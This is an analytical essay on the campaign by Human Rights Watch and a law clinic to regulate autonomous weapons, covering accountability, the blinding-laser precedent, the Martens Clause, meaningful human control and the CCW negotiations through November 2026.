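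The families could also sue the government, but American law largely protects it from claims over military policy, combat and events abroad. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. Relatives sued the United States and companies that built the ship's air defense system, but the courts dismissed the claims.

International law is more promising. A state is responsible for violations by its armed forces, and Human Rights Watch and the clinic concede that lawyers could assign responsibility to the state "relatively easily". But another government usually has to bring the claim. Iran did so over Flight 655, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million without admitting liability.

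Critics think this chain already contains enough responsible people. Schmitt argued in 2013 that anyone who programs or deploys a weapon remains answerable for doing so, even if nobody controls the particular attack. In 2019 the CCW's members adopted by consensus a guiding principle, which Shany and Shereshevsky quote, that states must ensure accountability by keeping such systems under "a responsible chain of human command and control". Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, has proposed "war torts", under which states would pay for serious violations without proof that any individual was guilty.

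Human Rights Watch and the clinic reject compensation without fault as a substitute for punishment. They want punishment to deter others and to show victims that somebody wronged them, and they quote the Nuremberg tribunal: "Crimes against international law are committed by men, not by abstract entities." Critics have more trouble answering their comparison with human soldiers. A soldier who murders civilians is guilty even if the commander had no reason to expect it, but when a machine does the same thing, there may be nobody to convict until a commander has had warning.

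Much of the accountability gap is older than autonomous weapons, as Flight 655 shows. People decided to fire on the airliner, and the families still lost in court. The law imposes no liability for many deadly mistakes in war, whether a person or a machine makes them. Autonomous weapons add a narrower gap, and states could close much of it by making it a crime to deploy a weapon recklessly. In 2025 Human Rights Watch and the clinic added that operators cannot foresee what an opaque AI system will do. But deploying a weapon whose behavior nobody can predict itself looks reckless. The accountability argument therefore supports strict rules on deployment at least as well as it supports a ban.

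### The ban on blinding lasers

In November 2015, Human Rights Watch and the clinic took up the practical question of whether states would ban a weapon before using it. *Precedent for Preemption*, their memorandum for CCW delegates, pointed out that CCW members had already done so in October 1995, when they adopted Protocol IV, which prohibits the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. China and the United States had both been developing such weapons.

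Human Rights Watch and the clinic found the same concerns in the debates over blinding lasers and autonomous weapons. Delegates in 1995 called blinding lasers inhumane and worried about civilians. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, warned that a blinding laser would cost no more than an ordinary rifle and would soon reach terrorists and criminals. In July 2015 more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers made a similar prediction about autonomous weapons, calling them the "Kalashnikovs of tomorrow".

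The 1995 talks also provided a response to governments that thought existing law was sufficient. India and Sweden believed that blinding lasers were already illegal but still wanted a protocol, because a general principle leaves room for argument about each new weapon. Other governments feared losing useful technology, so the drafters exempted lasers used for aiming and measuring distance. The United States accepted the ban on that condition. Surgeons now routinely use lasers to correct eyesight, and no state is known to have used a blinding laser weapon in war.

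Crootof replied within weeks. In *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015), she combined her own historical study of weapons bans with one by Sean Watts, another law professor, and listed 12 conditions that make a ban more likely to succeed, including that the weapon is ineffective or replaceable, that its effects are well understood, that armies have not yet adopted it, and that inspectors can detect violations. Blinding lasers met many of these conditions. States knew what they were giving up, and they kept other lasers that temporarily dazzle enemy troops. For autonomous weapons, Crootof found that only one condition, pressure from civil society, clearly favored a ban. She thought these weapons were more like the crossbow and the submarine, which states had tried and failed to prohibit.

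A large part of the problem is that autonomy is so broad. Engineers can add it to almost any weapon, whereas a blinding laser is one device with one purpose. Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, complained that nobody had offered a coherent legal definition of autonomy. Even the narrow laser rule has odd results. *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?*, a guest post at Just Security, noted that an army may not use a laser designed to blind a soldier permanently but may use one that burns the soldier to death.

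Human Rights Watch and the clinic had acknowledged in the memorandum that autonomous weapons, unlike blinding lasers, might transform warfare. They concluded that this made a ban more urgent. Crootof answered that it also made states less willing to accept one. She was right on this point, because generals will be reluctant to give up a weapon that could transform warfare.

The precedent has weakened further since 2015. Protocol IV worked because states acted before armies had the weapon, but Russia has reportedly been using autonomous drones in Ukraine since 2025. The protocol also does not prohibit development or production, both of which the campaign wanted to ban. It still shows that the CCW can adopt a humanitarian ban by consensus, and that a carefully worded rule can ban a weapon without banning related technology. Crootof herself favored regulating autonomous weapons through a general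 treaty, with later protocols on particular problems such as accountability and proliferation.

### The Martens Clause and public opinion

*Precedent for Preemption* had also relied on the Martens Clause, the subject of a separate 46-page report, *Heed the Call*, in August 2018. The clause is named after Fyodor Martens, a Russian diplomat at the Hague peace conference of 1899. Delegates could not agree on the status of civilians who took up arms against an occupying army, so he proposed wording to assure them that people would have some protection where the treaty had no rule. The modern version, in Protocol I, keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that no treaty covers.

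Human Rights Watch and the clinic apply the two phrases separately. They interpret the principles of humanity as requiring humane treatment and respect for life and dignity. Their evidence here is mostly that machines lack qualities such as compassion and any understanding of death, so this half of the case depends on whether the dignity argument succeeds.

As evidence of public conscience, they cited calls for a ban from scientists, religious leaders, companies and human rights groups. By July 2018, according to Human Rights Watch, 26 states supported a ban and more than 100 wanted some kind of binding instrument. The report treats expert statements as better evidence of conscience than surveys because experts have thought about the subject for longer. That is an awkward way to measure the public's conscience, particularly because the experts who sign open letters are self-selected.

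Lawyers also disagree about what the clause can do. Some treat humanity and public conscience as independent standards, under which a weapon that offends either is illegal. An American military tribunal at Nuremberg gave them some support in 1948 when it called the clause "much more than a pious declaration". Other lawyers, including the Italian jurist Antonio Cassese, thought it only helps courts interpret existing rules. Schmitt described it as a failsafe for gaps in the law and saw no gap here, since distinction and proportionality apply to every weapon. Human Rights Watch and the clinic answer that those rules are general and that no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons.

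In an August 2018 article for Human Rights Watch, Docherty wrote that the clause creates a legal duty "to consider the moral implications of emerging technology". This modest claim is easy to defend, but a government can consider the implications and still build the weapon. She also made the more ambitious claim that autonomous weapons would fail both parts of the test, which implies that they are already unlawful.

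The example of nuclear weapons weakens the ambitious claim. In 1996 the International Court of Justice called the Martens Clause an effective way to deal with rapid changes in military technology, but it would not declare nuclear weapons illegal in every circumstance, even though much of the world had condemned them for decades. Shany and Shereshevsky, who are sympathetic to using the clause, warn that powerful states may ignore a rule derived from general principles. They cite ICRC guidance from 2009, which relied on such principles to say that soldiers should use the least harmful means against some lawful targets. Major military powers largely rejected it. The clause is more useful as a reason for states to write a new rule than as a replacement for one.

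Polls show that most people dislike the weapons. In 2013 Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts, had the polling company YouGov ask 1,000 Americans how they felt about the trend toward completely autonomous weapons in war. Fifty-five percent opposed it and 26 percent favored it.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots later commissioned a larger survey from Ipsos, conducted online in 2018 with roughly 500 or 1,000 people in each of 26 countries. Ipsos told respondents that the UN was reviewing the strategic, legal and moral implications of weapons that could select and attack targets without human intervention, then asked how they felt about the use of such weapons in war. Sixty-one percent opposed it and 22 percent favored it. Opposition was 60 percent in China, 59 percent in Russia and 52 percent in the United States. Two-thirds of opponents said the weapons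 would "cross a moral line".

The campaign paid for that poll, but the wording was reasonably fair, and the result is close to Carpenter's. A bigger weakness is that neither question mentioned any benefit of the weapons or asked what people would think if an enemy had them. Michael Horowitz, who later oversaw the Pentagon's revision of its directive, tested the effect of such information in survey experiments published in 2016. Americans were much more willing to use autonomous weapons when told that these would protect American troops, and more willing to develop them when told that other countries or armed groups were doing so.

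## From a call for a ban to a draft treaty, and where to negotiate it

Until 2016 Human Rights Watch and the clinic mostly told governments what to prohibit. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, their April 2016 memorandum for CCW delegates, focused on what people should keep doing themselves. Over the next decade human control replaced the ban as the center of their proposal, and it is also a central idea in the draft that government experts discussed in Geneva in September 2026.

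### Control over each attack

Human Rights Watch and the clinic used "meaningful human control" to mean human control over choosing and attacking targets. They borrowed a definition from Article 36, under which people should control when, where and how they use a weapon, what or whom they use it against, and its effects. They wanted this control over every individual attack, so approving an operation as a whole would not be enough.

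A single rule requiring human control could then address most of their earlier concerns. Someone who controls an attack can weigh the harm to civilians, hold back out of mercy, and answer for the result. A treaty with this rule would also narrow the accountability gap, because a court could convict a commander for using a weapon without that control, whatever the weapon did. In the case of the drone and the minibus, prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone meant to kill civilians.

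Governments had written control into weapons law before. A 1907 Hague convention allowed unanchored sea mines only if they became harmless within an hour of leaving the control of whoever laid them. The 1997 landmine treaty bans antipersonnel mines that a victim sets off, but not mines that a soldier detonates by remote control. Human Rights Watch and the clinic also cited a 1986 case in which Nicaragua sued the United States for supporting the contra rebels. The International Court of Justice held that the United States lacked "effective control" of the operations in which the contras broke the law, and so was not responsible for those violations. The case shows that courts can apply a control test, but it is an awkward precedent for a campaign that wants more accountability, because a government can escape liability under such a test by leaving others in control of operations.

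At least nine states mentioned human control at the CCW's 2014 meeting on autonomous weapons, and at least 27 did in 2015, though they did not agree on what it meant. Israel and the United States preferred the phrase "appropriate human judgment", which is close to the standard in the Pentagon's directive. Human Rights Watch and the clinic thought requiring "control" was more likely to give a person the power to reverse a machine's decision.

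They still asked for a ban in the memorandum and again that December in *Making the Case* (2016). They considered banning fully autonomous weapons equivalent to requiring human control. But the two demands differ for a weapon that people can control in some places and not in others. A ban must either cover the radar-hunting Harpy or exempt it, whereas a requirement of human control could allow it over open sea and forbid it over a city.

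### The proposed treaty, applied to one drone

The clinic spent much of 2019 turning the idea into treaty provisions for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Its team studied government positions, legal precedents and technical papers, and consulted lawyers, ethicists and engineers, according to the International Human Rights Clinic (2020). The campaign released the provisions in November 2019. Human Rights Watch and the clinic explained them at length the following October in *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020).

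The treaty would apply to every weapon that selects and attacks targets by processing sensor data. It would include a general obligation for states to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force. Because this obligation governs conduct rather than particular machines, it could cover unforeseen technology and would apply to police as well as armies.

The treaty would bar states from developing, producing or using two kinds of weapons. The first are those that by their nature operate without meaningful human control, such as weapons whose machine learning makes their effects unpredictable or impossible to explain. The second are those that select people as targets using data such as weight, heat or sound. States could keep all other autonomous weapons, but would have positive duties to ensure that people controlled their use.

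Human Rights Watch and the clinic divided control into decision-making, technological and operational components, none of which would be sufficient alone. An operator should understand the surroundings and what the weapon might identify as a target, and have time to think. The weapon should be predictable and reliable, and a person should be able to intervene after launch. There should also be limits on where and how long it operates and what it may attack.

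A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. If an operator picks out a tank, the treaty would not apply, because a person chose the target. If software looks for tanks by itself, the treaty would apply, and it would prohibit the drone if the software's behavior were too unpredictable for anyone to control. It would also prohibit a version that looked for soldiers, however accurate. A version that looked only for tanks would be legal, even though it would kill the crews. Drafters could work with this distinction, but it fits badly with the argument about dignity, since the men inside the tank have no more chance of mercy than a man standing beside it.

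The positive duties would then govern how an army used the tank-hunting version. A commander could probably send it over an empty valley for 20 minutes if scouts had just seen tanks there, but not over a town for six hours. The operator would have to know that the software sometimes mistook tractors for tanks. A radio link would let someone call off the attack, but jamming can cut the link, and jamming is one of the main reasons armies want drones that can finish an attack alone.

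The proposal does not settle whether the link is compulsory, or how many minutes or square miles are too many. Human Rights Watch and the clinic left these details to the negotiators, which is normal for an outline, but the answers would determine which weapons armies could keep. It is also unclear whether the commander in the valley controls the "individual attack" the 2016 memorandum was about, because the software still chooses which tank to hit.

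This proposal is much narrower than the one in *Losing Humanity* and is a considerable concession to Schmitt. Under it, the legality of most autonomous weapons would depend on how soldiers used them.

### The Red Cross position

In May 2021 the ICRC, whose views on the laws of war are unusually influential with governments, also called for a treaty. The ICRC (2022) said states should prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, prohibit the use of any autonomous weapon to target people, and regulate other autonomous weapons. The ICRC (2026) restated this position in March, with limits on the type of target and on the duration, area and scale of an operation. It also wants people to supervise the weapons and be able to deactivate them, and would allow their use only where no civilians are present.

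Human Rights Watch and the clinic support the same two prohibitions and the same general structure. In *Crunch Time on Killer Robots*, Human Rights Watch (2021) and the clinic treated an unpredictable weapon as one that lacks meaningful human control. A weapon can also lack that control while being predictable, such as a drone that reliably attacks every truck in a province for a week without anyone controlling the individual attacks. The ICRC would deal with such a drone through the limits on time and area.

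The ICRC is stricter about protecting civilians. Its rule would confine autonomous weapons to places such as the open sea and front lines emptied of civilians. The joint reports by Human Rights Watch and the clinic call for limits but don't specify that one. However, the two groups want a broader treaty that draws on human rights law and covers policing.

*Crunch Time* also answered India, Russia and the United States, which thought existing law sufficient. It argued that disagreement about what the law requires shows that states need to clarify it. This is a fair reason to want a treaty, but the same disagreement gives reason to doubt that those governments would agree on one, particularly in a body where each has a veto.

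### Whether to leave the CCW

In December 2021, the CCW's review conference gave its experts a mandate only to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". Eleven months later, in *An Agenda for Action*, Human Rights Watch and the clinic urged governments to negotiate elsewhere. The two organizations wanted a forum whose members shared the goal of a treaty, voted on disputed points, set a deadline, and admitted a wide range of states and civil society groups.

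They thought two kinds of forum could meet these criteria. Willing governments could run an independent process, as they had for landmines and cluster munitions. The landmine negotiations took 14 months. Or the UN General Assembly could open negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. A UN process would answer doubts about the legitimacy of a treaty made outside the UN, but it might give campaigners less access. In 2017 the negotiators shut civil society groups and the ICRC out of the sessions that finalized the text. In the clinic's announcement of *Crunch Time*, Docherty had preferred an independent process (International Human Rights Clinic, 2021).

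An obvious objection is that such a treaty would bind few of the countries investing heavily in these weapons, among which the International Human Rights Clinic (2022) itself listed China, India, Israel, Russia, South Korea, Turkey and the United States. Human Rights Watch and the clinic replied that more than half of the countries with cluster munition stockpiles, and two-thirds of the producers and users, had joined the talks on banning them. They added that the nuclear powers' absence from the 2017 talks on banning nuclear weapons had made a strong text easier to agree on, and that a clear rule would stigmatize autonomous weapons even among governments that stayed out.

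The first reply is the best, because many middle-sized countries make drones and some of them might join. The nuclear example is much less encouraging, since no nuclear-armed state has joined that treaty. Stigma also depends on outsiders being able to tell what happened, and they may not be able to tell from a drone's wreckage whether a person chose its target. Even established bans have weakened under threat. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have left the landmine treaty since 2025 because they fear Russia.

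### Regional meetings and the General Assembly

Supporters of a treaty stayed in the CCW but also began working outside it. In February 2023, Costa Rica hosted a regional conference where governments from Latin America and the Caribbean called for a binding instrument. Trinidad and Tobago, the Philippines and Sierra Leone held similar meetings. In April 2024, Austria hosted governments from around the world in Vienna for a conference called "Humanity at the Crossroads", as Common Dreams noted.

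In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it. The resolution arranged two days of informal consultations in New York in May 2025, and Human Rights Watch and the clinic published *A Hazard to Human Rights* for the meeting. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), the meeting was meant to focus on subjects that had got less attention in Geneva, including ethics, security and human rights.

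No country has a veto in the Assembly, and states outside the CCW can take part. The Assembly's disarmament committee voted on the subject again in October 2026, but the Assembly has not opened treaty negotiations. Many governments that voted for consultations still wanted to negotiate in the CCW, so the decision went back to the CCW's meetings in Geneva.

### The draft and the November conference

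On September 1, 2026, Docherty addressed the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts, which had been drafting possible rules for three years. She spoke for Human Rights Watch, not the clinic, and urged states to adopt the draft "in either its current form or a stronger one". In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), she singled out paragraph 36, which recognizes the need for human control and judgment. Its components include:

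- oversight by a responsible chain of command, so that a person can assess whether an attack meets legal obligations and ethical considerations;
- limits on the scale, duration and area of an operation, the type of target and the number of attacks;
- assurance that only a person can change the system's targets or mission;
- the ability to deactivate or neutralize the weapon.

Docherty wanted to keep all of these and to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". She also wanted to extend the prohibitions to weapons that target people and to add references to human rights law, but said these changes could wait for negotiations. Leaving them for later was risky because the same governments could block them again in the CCW, but insisting on them now risked losing the draft. On September 7, Human Rights Watch reported in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations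 Growing* (2026) that the experts had adopted a final text. It considered the text enough to start negotiations, though not a full reflection of the experts' progress.

The review conference opened on November 16. Brazil, Mexico and Panama joined Austria, Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand in pressing hardest for a binding treaty, which they wanted within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's reporting. France suggested a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany suggested an "international instrument".

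The United States wanted five more years of expert work on a non-binding instrument. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) describes a November 4 paper in which the United States argued that states could adopt and update voluntary rules faster than a treaty, and that a treaty would create separate law for the countries that ratified it. The United States also asserted that autonomous functions can reduce the risk to civilians. The point about updating is reasonable, since a treaty written around today's software could become outdated. But spending five more years on voluntary rules would undercut their main advantage, which is speed.

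Russia opposed any formal negotiations. On the first day it disrupted the conference with a dispute over observers' rights (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026), and delegates had to continue informally. Løvold (2026) writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia also refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that supporters of a treaty softened their demands in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing (Stanciuc, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’: UN puts off 'killer robot' rules*, 2026).

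Before dawn on Saturday, November 21, the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with the experts to report in 2028. The decision leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding, and any one government can still stop it from becoming law. The Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called the deal a significant achievement, while a diplomat from a country that wanted a treaty called it "disappointing but could have been much worse", according to *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters story in The News International. In 2021 the same body had agreed only to elaborate "possible measures", so five years of diplomacy had produced a commitment to work on a single document.

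### Why the counts of supporters differ

Reports on the conference gave very different numbers of supporting states because the numbers measured different kinds of support. In 2024, 166 governments, including the United States, voted for a resolution about consultations. Edwards quotes Stop Killer Robots as saying that 130 countries support a binding instrument and that more than 70 are ready to move forward with negotiations. The 130 must include countries outside the CCW, which has only 128 parties.

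Midway through the conference, the coalition published a lower figure in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The figure probably covers only CCW members, and it is close to the "around 100" that Reuters reported. Older counts are lower still because they measured support for an outright ban, which the International Human Rights Clinic (2020) put at 30 states in October 2020. Support for a treaty has certainly grown, but part of the apparent growth came from asking governments to support something milder than a ban.

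### How much of this was the clinic's doing

Paragraph 36 resembles the clinic's components of control, especially in its limits on time, area and targets and the ability to switch off the weapon. But the ICRC proposed much the same limits. The paragraph's mention of a chain of command is similar to the guiding principles that CCW members adopted in 2019, and "judgment" was the Americans' preferred word. The shared wording therefore shows that the clinic's ideas were mainstream, but it does not establish that the drafters got them from the clinic. Both the clinic and the ICRC also wanted a prohibition on weapons that target people, which the draft lacked.

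Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. By 2015, before the joint memorandum appeared, more than two dozen governments were discussing human control, and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights had used the full phrase. Roff and Moyes (2016) offered delegates a framework for the concept at the same April meeting, in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*. The memorandum mostly contributed legal precedents and an argument about liability.

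Citations are also weak evidence of the clinic's influence. Christof Heyns cited *Losing Humanity* in his 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council, which helped put the subject on the diplomatic agenda. But his predecessor, Philip Alston, had raised lethal robots at the UN in 2010, before the clinic published anything about them.

The clinic's effect on the coalition is easier to establish. It drafted the treaty elements with Human Rights Watch, and the campaign adopted them. Stop Killer Robots' 2021 guide for policymakers, *Stopping Killer Robots*, repeats the three components of control. Human Rights Watch also contributed connections that a law school could not. Charli Carpenter, who commissioned the 2013 poll, argued in *"Lost" Causes* (2014) that new issues tend to reach the global agenda once a few well-connected organizations adopt them. A group of academics had been calling for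 limits on military robots since 2009, but the subject got far more attention after Human Rights Watch took it up.

The ICRC was probably more influential with governments than either. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2012 directive, told Defense One in 2021 that many states were "likely to take their cues from the ICRC". In November 2026 the ICRC also used the campaign's language in the title of a statement on autonomous weapons that urged states to preserve "meaningful human control".

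Some scholars who favor regulation have criticized the campaign's strategy. Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, two German political scientists, argued in *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021) that the campaign had copied the landmine and cluster munition campaigns too closely. Like Crootof, they objected that autonomy is a function, not a single device that a treaty can name. They also thought it risky to rely on the claim that machines cannot tell soldiers from civilians, because better technology could undermine it. In a 2019 article they had urged campaigners to put human dignity first.

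The 2021 article was right about the original demand for a ban, but the clinic had already moved away from that demand by the time the article appeared. The proposed treaty elements regulate a function and include a prohibition based on dignity. But the early claims about indiscriminate machines remained a convenient target. In November 2026 the United States was still arguing that nobody had shown autonomous weapons to be inherently indiscriminate, although the treaty that Human Rights Watch and the clinic now proposed did not depend on that claim.
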